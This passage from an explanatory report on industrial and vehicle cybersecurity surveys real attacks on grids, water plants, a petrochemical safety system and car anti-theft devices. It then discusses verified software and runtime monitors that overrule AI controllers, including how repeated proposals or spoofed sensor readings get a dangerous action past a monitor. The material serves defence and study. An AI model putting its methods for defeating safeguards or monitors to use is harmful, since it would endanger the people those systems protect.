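Outside analysts estimated that about 1,000 centrifuges broke. The plant replaced them and went on enriching uranium. NDTV's *Iran Dials Up Cyber Attack Pressure, Targets Supermarkets, Water Systems* attributes the worm to the United States and Israel, as most accounts do, and says the attack pushed Iran to build up its own cyber programme.

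In December 2015, attackers cut off electricity to more than 230,000 people in Ukraine. The three distribution companies they hit had firewalls between their office and control networks and required passwords for remote access. The attackers got into the office networks through infected email attachments and stole the passwords, which were enough to log in because there was no second login step. They then opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations through the operators' own control screens. They ruined the firmware, or built-in software, of devices that carried commands to the substations, so the companies could not close the breakers from the control room. Engineers drove out and closed them by hand, restoring power within about six hours.

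A year later, attackers used malware that could send commands to grid equipment without a human operator. It hit one transmission substation near Kyiv and cut off about a fifth of the city's electricity for roughly an hour, until staff restored the supply manually. The malware also tried to disable protective relays, which disconnect a line before a fault can damage equipment, but failed because of an error in the attackers' code. If it had succeeded, staff might have switched the lines back on without any protection.

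The 2017 Triton attack on a Saudi petrochemical plant targeted the safety instrumented system, which was separate from the ordinary controls but reachable through the plant's network. Each safety controller had a key switch to block changes to its program, but staff had left the switches in the position that allowed changes. The attackers installed their own code, which apparently contained a mistake. The controllers' redundant processors disagreed, and the controllers shut the plant down, as designed. This happened twice, and engineers treated the first shutdown as an equipment fault.

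Investigators never established what the attackers planned to do next. They may have wanted only to halt production. But if they had disabled the safety system without being noticed, they could then have used the ordinary controls to cause an explosion or a gas leak, and nothing would have shut the plant down automatically.

### Poland's wind and solar farms

On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, attackers hit at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a heat and power plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national incident response team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

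Each of these farms feeds the grid through an unstaffed substation, which the regional grid operator monitors and controls remotely. A single device at each substation served as both the firewall and the gateway for maintenance staff logging in from outside. Anyone on the internet could reach it, and logging in required only a password. Some of these devices had gone unpatched for long periods, and companies in the industry often reuse accounts and passwords at several sites. Dividing the internal network into zones, as many of the farms had done, didn't help because the same device enforced the division, so an attacker who controlled it could enter every zone.

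Much of the equipment inside still had its default passwords. The attackers used them to load corrupted firmware onto the controllers that linked most of the substations to the grid operator, and those controllers then restarted endlessly. A check on the firmware's digital signature, like the one Tesla added to its gateways, might have prevented this. Some of the controllers offered such a check, but nobody had switched it on. Even if it had been on, an attacker could have bypassed it through a flaw that the manufacturer fixed only in a later version.

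The attackers logged in to operators' computers at the substations that still had the installer's default password and ran a wiper, a program that destroys files. If someone had changed the password, the attackers tried to break it, failed, and left the computer undamaged.

The grid operator could no longer monitor the farms or control them remotely, but they kept generating electricity. CERT Polska judged that the attackers had enough access to create a risk of interrupting generation, so they may have lacked the time, knowledge or wish to interrupt it. Losing all 30 sites at once would not have destabilised the national grid at that time.

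### Poland's two heat plants

Intruders had been exploring the large heat and power plant's network since March 2025, especially its industrial controls. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that they also carried out the December attack. The plant's monitoring software had flagged a probable password theft months before the attack, but the later intruders still got in remotely through accounts that had no second login step.

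On 29 December, the attackers used stolen administrator rights to send their wiper to computers throughout the organisation. The antivirus software did not recognise it, and it was already running on more than 100 machines when another security program stopped it. That program used decoy files, which nobody had a reason to change, and blocked any program that began to change them. The attackers tried again the same day with a slightly altered wiper, which also failed. They had changed how it finished its work, which suggests that they did not know what had stopped it. They did overwrite parts of the disks on one server, after restarting it under their own operating system, but the plant's customers did not lose heat.

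At about 7 a.m. the same day, the steam turbine and water treatment system stopped at a smaller heat and power plant, which supplies about 50,000 people. Maintenance was under way, so staff assumed the contractors had made a mistake and reported the stoppage for information only. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, describes an investigation of more than three months that traced the stoppage to a wind farm.

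A private mobile network connected the two. The regional grid operator used it to exchange data with power sites, and one of the plant's controllers had a SIM card for it and was not exposed to the internet. The grid operator required its communication with each wind farm's controller to run over a serial link, a simple connection that makes it hard for an intruder to move between networks. The wind farm complied, but no rule covered the maintenance interface of the mobile router on that link. The farm had connected this interface to its ordinary network, behind the firewall that the attackers had taken over.

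Once they controlled the router, the attackers could search the private network, which let any device contact any other. They found the heat plant's controller, whose administrator account still had the default password. The plant had relied on outsiders being unable to join the network, but the attackers had taken over a device that was already on it. CERT Polska knows of no earlier real attack by this route. It found that the same configuration is common in Poland and believes it is widespread abroad. It advises trusting such a network no more than the internet.

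The attackers twice failed to log in to the plant's own firewall, but they had already bypassed it. They explored the plant's network for a week, including on Christmas Day, when few people were likely to be watching. Then they stopped several Siemens PLCs and locked them with a password. The operators reset the PLCs to their factory settings and reloaded saved copies of the programs. This kept the outage short, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

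The recovery also involved some luck. The operators began restoring the PLCs at about 7:30, but the attackers were in the network until about 10:10 and could perhaps have stopped the PLCs again or found and destroyed the saved programs. Resetting the PLCs erased their logs, and the attackers wrecked the controller they had come in through, so the investigators had to work backwards from the damage.

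### Who attacked Poland

CERT Polska found that the servers and routers used in the attack largely matched those of a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, which had no publicly known record of destructive attacks. The security company ESET blamed Sandworm, the group behind the Ukrainian blackouts, according to ThaiCERT's *Sandworm Hackers Target Polish Power Plants Using DynoWiper Malware* (2026). CERT Polska saw some resemblance to Sandworm's tools, but too little to tell whether Sandworm took part. Western governments associate Static Tundra with the FSB, Russia's security service, and Sandworm with Russian military intelligence.

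The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack* reported that in July 2026, Britain and EU member states blamed the attack on Center 16, the FSB's signals intelligence arm. This fits CERT Polska's evidence better than ESET's view does, although the governments may also have had secret intelligence. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* says that 500,000 people could have lost their electricity. That looks doubtful, because CERT Polska gives almost the same number for the large plant's heat customers and found that the attack on the wind and solar farms did not threaten the grid's stability.

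### American water systems in July 2026

The attacks on Minnesota's water systems on 26 and 27 July 2026 were simpler. State officials described more than 30 systems as "impacted". According to Stengle and Tucker (2026), in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant*, this meant that investigators had confirmed malicious activity in a system's technology, whether or not anyone's water service had suffered.

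Braham, a city of about 1,700 people, had one of the more serious disruptions. The attackers shut down the controls of its well and treatment plant. Residents had only the water already in the tower, and the city asked them to use as little as possible. Workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow within a couple of hours, according to McLaughlin (2026) in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*.

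The attack disrupted other cities less. Plymouth, with about 80,000 people, had trouble with the mobile links to two water towers and several sewage pumping stations, but its crews kept the system running by hand. South St. Paul and Maple Plain also maintained their services after the attack affected their automated controls, The Hacker News reported, though Maple Plain declared a local emergency to support its response.

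Utilities elsewhere had the same problem. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), issued with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on 30 July, warned of incidents in at least seven states. Attackers had reached PLCs over the internet and changed the controllers' network addresses and passwords, so the utilities could no longer monitor or control them. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* later reported that attackers had targeted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems in at least 12 states that month.

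It is unclear which safeguard many of these utilities were relying on. McLaughlin reports that the attackers appeared to pick devices that were open to the internet with no further protection, such as those still using default passwords. Some owners may not have known their devices were exposed. CISA warned that operators, vendors and contractors had installed mobile modems that might be missing from a utility's records and routine security scans. A manager could therefore believe the pumps were isolated while a forgotten modem connected them to the internet.

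Outside contractors also made the targets more alike. The FBI noted that the similar network set-ups they provided may have let attackers repeat a success at one customer after another. This weakens the protection that unusual plant layouts were supposed to give. An attacker who only wants to lock people out of a PLC doesn't need to know how the rest of the plant works.

Most of the affected utilities kept operating by switching to manual control, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity*. In New Jersey, staff ran the systems by hand on site and nobody lost service, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The effects were worse in some places. The FBI mentioned flooding and loss of pressure in its warning, and CISA reported that some utilities had to tell customers to boil their water. Loss of pressure can let untreated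 groundwater seep into the pipes. The severity of an attack depended partly on whether the PLC controlled equipment or only monitored it, and partly on how well the utility could switch to manual operation.

CISA noted that some utilities had to operate manually for a sustained period, which is hard for a small utility. Cavendish, Vermont, has two water and wastewater operators, one of whom told NPR it was "scary" to be the only defense between Iran and the town's water. If a utility handed its routine decisions to AI, its staff would have to keep practicing manual operation, or they would gradually lose the ability to do it.

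Some operators avoid the problem by doing without remote access. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association had purposely left it out, telling McLaughlin that keeping such technology updated and secure would take too much time, money and expertise. For utilities that do need mobile links, the FBI and EPA listed private mobile networks among the safer options. But the Polish case suggests that devices on these networks should not be able to contact one another unless they need to, and CERT Polska recommends the same.

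American intelligence agencies judged that Iran was probably behind the Minnesota attacks, according to officials cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). CyberAv3ngers, a group believed to be linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, claimed responsibility for the wider wave of attacks. The US government had not confirmed this, according to CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*.

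### Disabling shutdowns and alarms

A utility soon notices when it cannot log in to its own PLC. On 22 July, four days before the Minnesota attacks, seven US agencies warned of intrusions that are much harder to notice. The warning appeared in an update to their April advisory, the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

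At one American site, attackers had loaded an altered program onto a PLC. The program kept the code for normal functions but overrode the instructions that held the equipment within safe limits. The agencies also found changes that disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could enter an unsafe condition without warning the operators. The attackers also manipulated the data on operators' screens, as the makers of Stuxnet had done.

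This is more worrying than the lockouts, though it has attracted less attention. Manual operation rescued most of the water systems, but staff switch to it only when they notice that the automatic controls have failed. If the pumps seem to be working and no alarm sounds, they have no reason to check. The advisory reports that the wider campaign caused operational disruption and financial loss in a few cases, but it reports no injuries.

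Attackers can disable shutdown logic more easily if it runs on the same PLC as the ordinary controls, because a single intrusion reaches both. A separate safety instrumented system would make this harder, although the Triton attackers reached such a system.

The attackers first copied the programs from the PLCs, which would have helped them learn how each process worked. They put some of their changes into reusable modules, blocks of code that a program can call from many places. An engineer who checked only the main program could miss these changes, so the update added guidance on inspecting the modules.

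A similar campaign by CyberAv3ngers, which began in November 2023, compromised at least 75 devices. Its best-known victim was a water facility in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, where the attackers made the machines display anti-Israel messages. The messages were alarming but easy to notice, whereas overriding safety limits while leaving everything else working takes more skill. It also suggests that at least some of the attackers now want more than publicity.

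One recommended safeguard is a physical switch on many PLCs that blocks changes to the program when set to "run". Staff at the Saudi plant had left a similar switch in the wrong position. A remote attacker cannot turn the switch, but the FBI later warned water utilities to inspect the program before turning it themselves, because they may otherwise lock in a program that an attacker has already altered. Saved copies need the same inspection. The quick recovery at the smaller Polish plant depended on copies that the attackers had not tampered with.

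### Attackers who use AI

In August 2026, US agencies warned that attackers were using AI to write scripts aimed at Siemens PLCs. According to the NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), the attackers searched for poorly protected PLCs exposed to the internet, then used scripts disguised as ordinary monitoring tools. The scripts could read and change a PLC's memory and program. Targets ranged from the S7-300 series, which included the PLCs at Natanz, to safety controllers in the newer S7-1500 series.

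The attackers exploited weaknesses that were already public and built their scripts on a public software library. AI's role was to help them combine the two and revise the result quickly, which the agencies think greatly reduces the skill and time such an attack requires. The advisory describes reconnaissance, testing and preparation and gives no example of damage, but the agencies expect the attackers to move on to disruption.

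The same month, news emerged that a small British power plant had shut down for four days after an attack attributed to Iranian hackers. ITPro's *Iran power plant closure is a warning to all businesses* quotes Markus Mueller of the security firm Nozomi Networks, who compared the attack to the American water attacks and described a group that uses AI-generated scripts to find exposed PLCs. Mueller was relying on press reports. The British government has not said whether the attack affected the plant's controls or whether the operators disconnected the plant as a precaution.

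It is easy to overestimate AI's role in attacks. In the autumn of 2026, attackers raised the temperature in supermarket refrigerators in France and elsewhere in Europe to as high as 49 degrees Celsius. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said this was not an AI attack. The refrigeration systems were old, no longer received updates and were connected directly to the internet with default passwords, according to The New Indian Express article *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says*.

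AI can also write malware badly. The wiper that attackers used against the Polish manufacturing company contained a function that a language model had probably written, judging by the code's style and nonsensical comments. The function overwrote only part of each file, apparently to save time, but CERT Polska found that this was much slower than overwriting the whole file.

In an attempted intrusion at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, AI let the attacker work through known methods faster than a person could alone, but the attacker did not breach the plant's controls. Speed is of limited use against defenses that no known method can get past. But it leaves defenders less time to notice the attempts, and it lets one person try many more utilities, some of which will have weaker defenses.

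### Comparing the cases

| Case | Safeguard | How it failed | What limited the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, discovered 2010 | Isolation from the internet; operators' screens | People carried the worm in; the screens showed recorded readings | The plant replaced the broken centrifuges |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Firewalls and passwords for remote access | Attackers stole the passwords, and there was no second login step | Engineers closed the breakers by hand |
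| Ukraine, 2016 | Restricted access to grid controls; protective relays | Malware inside the network sent commands that the equipment accepted | Staff restored power manually; a coding error kept the malware from disabling the relays |
| Triton, 2017 | Separate safety system with a key switch | Staff had left the switch in the position that allowed changes | An error in the attackers' code led the controllers to shut the plant down |
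| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Firewall, network zones and passwords | One device enforced both the firewall and the zones; equipment had default passwords | The farms could generate without their link to the grid operator |
| Large Polish heat plant, 2025 | Remote login; antivirus software | Some accounts had no second login step; the antivirus missed the wiper | Decoy files exposed the wiper |
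| Smaller Polish heat plant, 2025 | Private mobile network | Any device could contact any other; a controller had its default password | Operators reloaded saved programs |
| US water systems, July 2026 | Passwords, where there were any | PLCs were open to the internet, some with default passwords | Stored water and manual operation |
| US sites in the July 2026 advisory | Shutdown and alarm logic | Attackers altered the PLCs' programs | Not public |
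| Monterrey | Barriers around the plant's controls | They did not fail | The same barriers |

Stuxnet exploited several zero-days, but the attacks on Poland and the American water systems relied mostly on default passwords and devices that their owners had left open to the internet. These attackers rarely had to adapt to a safeguard, because few safeguards were working. The one clear attempt to adapt within the same attack, the revised wiper at the large Polish plant, failed. Changing default passwords would have stopped or slowed much of what happened in 2025 and 2026, though this does not show that simple measures are enough against a determined attacker.

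Much of what limited the damage was out of the attackers' reach or did not depend on the compromised computers. Water stays in a tower when the PLC fails, and an engineer can close a breaker by hand. The attackers' mistakes also helped, most obviously in Ukraine in 2016 and at the Saudi plant, but defenders cannot count on them. An attacker who studied these cases would probably try to destroy the saved programs, or strike when few staff were available to go to the equipment.

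The public record may also make the defences look better than they are. Plants quickly notice when an attack stops a pump, and they can often recover, but an attacker who alters a program and waits may go unnoticed for months. Even after a stoppage, the smaller Polish plant might have gone on blaming its contractors if CERT Polska had not already been investigating similar attacks that happened the same day.

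## Why a single safety feature is not enough

Security engineers usually distrust any design in which one safeguard is all that prevents the harm. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Every safeguard works only under certain conditions.
2. An attacker can learn what those conditions are.
3. The attacker chooses which condition to attack.
4. Therefore, a system that rests on one safeguard is only as safe as that safeguard's weakest condition.

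Suppose a safeguard depends on $n$ conditions, and breaking condition $i$ costs the attacker $k_i$ in money, time and risk. An attacker who knows the costs pays only the lowest:

$$K = \min_i k_i$$

Attackers can choose the cheapest way to defeat a system. For example, a device that stops thieves from starting a car might use a cipher that would cost \$1 million to break, but bribing an employee to leak the key might cost \$50,000, and extracting it from a second-hand unit might cost \$500. The device then costs \$500 to defeat, and a stronger cipher would not change that. By contrast, if parts fail accidentally and at random, the chance of a failure is roughly the sum of the chances for each part, so improving any part helps a little.

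### Testing the premises

Every safeguard works only under certain conditions. A fence, for example, works only where it is standing. These conditions matter to security only if an attacker can change or exploit them.

Attackers do not always learn the conditions under which a safety feature fails, as the failed second wiper at the large Polish heat plant suggests, though they have a better chance with a product on general sale. Even attackers who know the conditions may be unable to meet them. For example, it is well known that a good cipher fails against someone who has the key, but most people can't get the key.

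A remote attacker cannot control some conditions, such as the position of the key switch in the Triton case.

More precisely, the system is as safe as the weakest condition that the attacker can find and reach. A single safeguard could therefore be enough if every condition an attacker could reach would take more resources to break than any attacker would commit. The dispute is mostly about whether such safeguards exist and how much of a machine they can protect.

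### Bypassed, disabled or turned against its owner

An attacker can disable a safeguard or bypass it by taking a route it does not cover. Researchers bypassed the web firewall at two unnamed carmakers with a request it classed as harmless, while the firewall went on inspecting requests. Intruders at an American plant disabled a safeguard by rewriting the shutdown logic.

In both cases the owner ends up roughly where they would have been without the safeguard, apart from any false confidence. But an attacker can leave people worse off than if they had no safeguard by using it against them. A safeguard that can lock, stop or shut something down carries this risk. So does an ordinary password. Attackers locked American water utilities out of their own controllers by changing the passwords.

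One example is the KARR Security System, a small device that car dealers, mostly in Southern California, have been installing under dashboards since 2017. Dealers use it to manage their stock and prevent theft, then offer it to buyers as a paid extra. Through a phone app, it can lock and unlock the doors, sound the horn, flash the lights and prevent the engine from starting. Every device relied on the same secret key. Once researchers at UC San Diego worked out that key, they could command any car with the device from up to five yards away. They estimate that at least 2.2 million cars have it.

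A thief could unlock a car through its anti-theft device instead of breaking a window. *Vulnerabilities in Car Anti-Theft Device* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a report that an attacker could also switch off the alarm. The same flaw therefore let an attacker disable one function and use others against the owner. The attacker could also strand a driver by blocking the ignition, but only if the engine was not already running, according to UC San Diego.

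The device stayed active even when the buyer declined to pay for it. Aaron Schulman, who led the research, said in KPBS's *UCSD researchers discover flaw in KARR anti-theft system* (2026) that about half the people who have the device do not know it. This makes the flaw hard to fix, because each owner has to install the update through the app. Removing the device means cutting and reconnecting wires connected to the ignition. According to *Evaluating the Security of BLE-controlled Aftermarket Car Security Systems* (Yu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the researchers told the company about the flaw in January 2025, and the company released the update in July 2026.

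All KARR devices shared one key that no owner could change, so the key was really part of the design rather than a secret, and Kerckhoffs would have assumed that the enemy knew it. Remote locking can be more secure than this. Yu and colleagues studied six such systems and judged three to have robust security. The researchers also suggest requiring someone to press a button inside the car before a new phone can connect, which a thief outside a locked car could not do. The danger of shared or guessable secrets was already known in 2019, when Axios' *Remote kill switches meant to secure cars could create new risks* described two anti-theft products with default passwords that an attacker could guess.

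### The car alarms and the trains

On 26 January 2026, a cyberattack disrupted Delta, a Russian company that provides alarms for homes, businesses and vehicles. Customers complained that they could not unlock their cars or silence the alarms, and some said that their engines had stopped while they were driving. The Record, in *Russian security systems firm Delta hit by cyberattack, services disrupted*, could not verify these reports. It also mentions home and commercial alarms stuck in emergency mode, but Cimpanu (2026), in *Cyberattack cripples cars across Russia*, found that home alarms seemed unaffected.

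It is unclear whether the attackers sent commands to the cars. Cimpanu notes that they might only have flooded Delta's servers with traffic, or destroyed data. If they only made the servers unreachable, the cars probably failed because their alarms could not work properly without them. An attacker would then not need a key or any knowledge of cars. Something similar seems to have happened in March 2026 to Intoxalock, which supplies breathalysers that drivers must pass before the engine will start. According to BeyondMachines' *Intoxalock Cyberattack Strands Thousands of Drivers Across 46 States*, attackers flooded its servers, the devices missed their calibration deadlines, and drivers could not start their cars.

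The Polish railways had a safeguard called "radio-stop", a signal that makes every train listening on the frequency brake at once. Anyone with a suitable radio could send it because the system had no encryption and didn't check who was sending the signal, as *Wired* explained in a report quoted by Super Punch's *The “cyberattack” on Poland's railway* (2023). Late on 25 August 2023, somebody sent it near Szczecin and stopped more than 20 trains. Traffic resumed about two and a half hours later, according to CFTS's *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland*, but more false signals followed elsewhere that weekend.

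Whoever sent the signals didn't have to break into anything, and the trains responded as their designers intended. The police arrested two men, one reportedly a police officer, over signals sent on the Sunday. An official linked the sabotage to support for Russia, and some of the broadcasts included the Russian national anthem. But Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023) also cites a cybersecurity website's view that a prank was more likely. Either explanation is believable because the safeguard was so easy to misuse.

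An emergency signal that needs no login can be reasonable, because a railway worker who sees a lorry on the track has seconds to stop the next train, and people could die if a login failed at that moment. The railway operator said the false signals did not endanger passengers. They caused hours of delay, whereas the signal might one day prevent a collision. The value of a safeguard depends on how much harm its misuse can do as well as how easy the misuse is, so removing the signal would probably have been a mistake. Authentication would still be an improvement if it worked instantly.

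### A stop button for a robotaxi fleet

A robotaxi company might have a button that remotely stops all its cars if someone compromises their software. An attacker who controls a car's main computer could make it ignore the command, unless the command reached the brakes by some other path. An attacker who stole the company's credentials could use the button against passengers by stopping all the cars.

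Disabling the button is simpler, because the attacker only has to block the radio signal. The designer must decide what a car does when it loses contact with the company. If the car keeps driving, blocking the signal defeats the button, but if it stops, an attacker can stop the car by blocking the signal, just as if they had pressed the button.

On the evening of 31 March 2026, about 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped on main roads in Wuhan. Some passengers were afraid to get out because traffic was passing on both sides, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). The police called it a system malfunction and reported no injuries. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) later reported in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) that the cars had lost their connection to Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered their "minimal risk" response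 of stopping where they were. The article also reported several rear-end collisions and a passenger stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours.

The Wuhan incident was not an attack, but an attacker who could cut the same connection would presumably have got the same result. China stopped issuing new robotaxi permits for several months, and a draft national standard now requires a car to respond sensibly on its own when it loses communication. That would have helped in Wuhan, but a car that can operate safely without contact with its company is also harder for the company to stop. A sensible compromise is for the car to keep driving only until it finds a safe place to pull over, though this depends on the car's own software, which the button was supposed to guard against.

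Cars that rely too heavily on remote help can also stall without a stop command. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. But they sent so many requests for confirmation that replies came late and some cars blocked junctions, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

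Regulators have reasons to want more remote control. Under California's new rules, emergency officials can send a message marking off an area, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes, according to The Robot Report. This could keep cars away from a fire, but a forged message could also clear them from a place where people need them. Companies could limit the damage by giving each car its own key and capping how many cars one person can stop, but each of these limits would also slow down a genuine emergency stop.

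### The case for one strong barrier

Some safeguards give a remote attacker almost no way to interfere with them. A spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure in a vessel overcomes the force of the spring. It has no software, so even an attacker who controls every computer in the plant can't send it a command to stay shut. A water plant can also install a chlorine pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose at normal flow, whatever commands its controller sends.

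These barriers work only under certain conditions. The valve must be large enough and free of rust, and the pipe leading to it must be open. If the plant buys a stronger solution, staff must recalculate the pump's limit. But staff can check all this with a wrench and a calculator, and most of these conditions change only when somebody visits the site.

A one-way data link has a transmitter on the sending side and no receiver, so readings can leave the plant but no command can come back along the link. This protects a plant that only needs to send data to an office or an AI model for analysis. It won't work if the model has to send commands back, for example to control pumps. It also doesn't block other ways into the plant, such as the one used by the Stuxnet worm, which reached Iran's Natanz enrichment plant without a network connection.

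Mechanical limits work best when the dangerous range lies well outside the useful one. That is often true of pressure in a tank, but seldom of driving. A governor could keep a robotaxi from reaching 200 km/h, but the car still has to be able to travel at 50 km/h and turn sharply, which is enough to kill someone. A strong barrier for such a machine has to distinguish safe movements from unsafe ones, so it usually involves software.

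### A helicopter that resisted its attackers

The best evidence that software can be such a barrier comes from HACMS, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Its main test vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013 a red team, professional hackers hired to attack the system, compromised the original version within an hour (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018, *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*). They could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

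The helicopter had a flight computer that kept it in the air and a mission computer that handled the camera and communication with the ground. All the mission software ran as one large program, so a flaw in any part exposed the rest. The engineers split it into compartments on top of seL4, a small operating system core (microkernel) that controls which memory each program can use and which programs can exchange messages. They then rewrote the most important parts in a programming language that rules out common memory errors. They left the camera software on ordinary Linux, which they expected to have flaws.

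seL4's roughly 10,000 lines of code come with a mathematical proof, checked by computer, that they behave as their specification says. One consequence concerns what a compartment can change. Let $W$ be the list of pairs $(a, b)$ in which compartment $a$ has permission to alter compartment $b$, and let $s_b$ be the contents of $b$ before $a$ acts and $s'_b$ the contents afterwards. Then

$$(a,b) \notin W \;\Rightarrow\; s'_b = s_b$$

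The camera compartment cannot alter other compartments without permission, however cleverly an attacker programs it. It can still send messages to compartments it has permission to contact, so the software that receives the camera's data has to check that data before using it.

The red team had six weeks to attack the rebuilt helicopter, with access to the source code and all the documentation. DARPA's *HACMS* reports that when they could not get in, the organisers gave them full control of the camera compartment, but they still could not get out of it or reach the flight controls. In February 2017 the team attacked the helicopter in flight with people on board. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes one attack through the camera software and another through a maintenance USB stick. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter stayed on course and the safety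 pilot never touched the controls.

This is much stronger evidence than most defences have, because the attackers knew the design, had already beaten the earlier version and started from inside the system. It also shows that attackers who know which conditions a safeguard depends on cannot always break those conditions. But this red team had only six weeks, and its report called the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack", not all. The engineers also accepted an unverified commercial operating system on the flight computer because the mission computer shielded it from the outside world.

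The helicopter also did not have to resist every kind of attacker. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised operator may give any order, including one that destroys the aircraft. They saw no straightforward remedy if someone stole an operator's identity, and they did not guarantee that orders would get through radio jamming.

### What a proof leaves out

A formal proof about software shows that the software has a certain property if certain assumptions hold. An attacker must either make an assumption false or do harm that the property does not rule out. In *BP*, Murray and van Oorschot (2018) point out that the proof concerns a mathematical model of the system, and that no proof can establish that the model matches the real machine. They found more than 8,300 web pages that mentioned the seL4 microkernel alongside words such as "unhackable", although the seL4 project carefully explains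 why its proofs do not show this.

*What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind the seL4 kernel's proof, including that the processor works correctly, that about 340 lines of low-level code are correct, and that no attached device bypasses the kernel to write to memory. The proof also leaves out about 1,200 lines of code that run at startup, and its secrecy guarantee does not cover information that leaks through timing.

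Researchers have broken some of the assumptions that proofs about software depend on. In the Rowhammer attack, a program reads some memory cells so often that neighbouring cells change, although most models of a computer assume that a cell changes only when something writes to it. The proof is still valid after such an attack, but for a slightly different computer from the one attacked. Proofs are still very useful, because a reviewer can concentrate on a short list of assumptions instead of searching thousands of lines of code.

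The specification can also be wrong or incomplete. An engineer could have correctly proved that every KARR device obeyed only commands made with the correct key without discovering that 2.2 million cars had the same key.

The largest security gaps in an AI-controlled system are its sensors and learned model. A verified kernel can stop compromised camera software from altering the steering program, but it will still deliver a picture of a misleading sign. Proving that the model reads signs correctly would require a precise definition of every image that counts as a stop sign, in any weather and with any sticker on it, and nobody has one. Researchers can prove narrower properties of learned controllers, but *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes this as hard for complex systems.

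### Letting a simple controller overrule the AI

With the simplex design, engineers don't have to prove anything about the AI. The design combines a capable AI controller that nobody has verified, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches control between them. *GURU* (2026) traces the design to a 2001 paper by Sha and lists later uses in aircraft and spacecraft. The simple controller does not have to do the AI's job; in a robotaxi, it might only be able to brake in the car's lane.

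The monitor must hand over control while the simple controller can still prevent harm. Suppose it checks a car every $\Delta$ seconds. The car is moving at speed $v$, the AI can accelerate it by at most $a$, and the brakes can slow it by $b$. In the worst case, the AI accelerates towards an obstacle until the next check. The monitor must therefore take over if the distance to the obstacle is less than

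$$d_{\min} = v\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}a\Delta^2 + \frac{(v + a\Delta)^2}{2b}$$

At 54 km/h (15 metres per second), with ten checks a second, $a = 3$ and $b = 6$ metres per second squared, this comes to about 21 metres. The calculation does not depend on how the AI works or whether an attacker has hijacked it. This makes the design attractive for security, because a company can retrain the AI every week without repeating the safety argument.

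This arrangement limits the AI's freedom of movement. If engineers can verify the simple controller only in a small region, the monitor has to interrupt the AI whenever it approaches the edge. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) enlarges the region by switching between several verified controllers. The design kept a mobile robot safe in tests with deliberately introduced faults.

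The guarantee also depends on how the monitor approves the AI's proposals. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, consider a monitor that wrongly approves a dangerous action 5% of the time. If the AI may try again after each refusal, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ dangerous proposals gets through is

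$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^k$$

The probability is 40% after 10 proposals and 92% after 50. This can happen even if the AI isn't malicious, because many planners routinely propose one action after another. Wan and colleagues solve this by having the monitor compute the whole set of permitted actions in advance, without using the AI's proposals. They prove that the limit on risk then holds for any AI, even if an attacker replaces it halfway through the journey.

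That proof requires that the AI has no other route to the controls. If a car's brakes obey any message on the CAN bus, an attacker with access to the bus could bypass both the monitor and the AI. The monitor and the simple controller must also run on a computer that the attacker cannot reprogram, and they need a correct model of the machine. If a wet road limits braking to 3 metres per second squared, the safe distance in the example grows from 21 metres to about 41, and a monitor that assumes a dry road would act too late.

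Above all, the monitor needs accurate positions for the car and the obstacle. If an attacker makes the obstacle seem 10 metres farther away than it is, the monitor in the example takes over at 11 metres instead of 21, and the car hits the obstacle at about 35 km/h even though the software has worked correctly. Wan and colleagues show that no monitor design can fully avoid this problem. To be useful, a monitor has to let the car proceed on at least 95% of clear roads, say. If blocked roads produce exactly the same readings as clear ones, it will let the car proceed on at least 95% of those too.

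*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) develops one response, which is to give the monitor a simpler perception system that engineers can verify. This system might detect only that something solid is ahead, without identifying it. An attacker who fools the AI's camera would still have to fool the simpler system, provided that system does not rely on the same camera.

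## Defence in depth and the independence of its layers

Defence in depth means using several safeguards so that the failure of one does not by itself cause harm. Backing up a robotaxi's AI with a simpler perception system is an example. How much this helps depends largely on how often the safeguards fail together.

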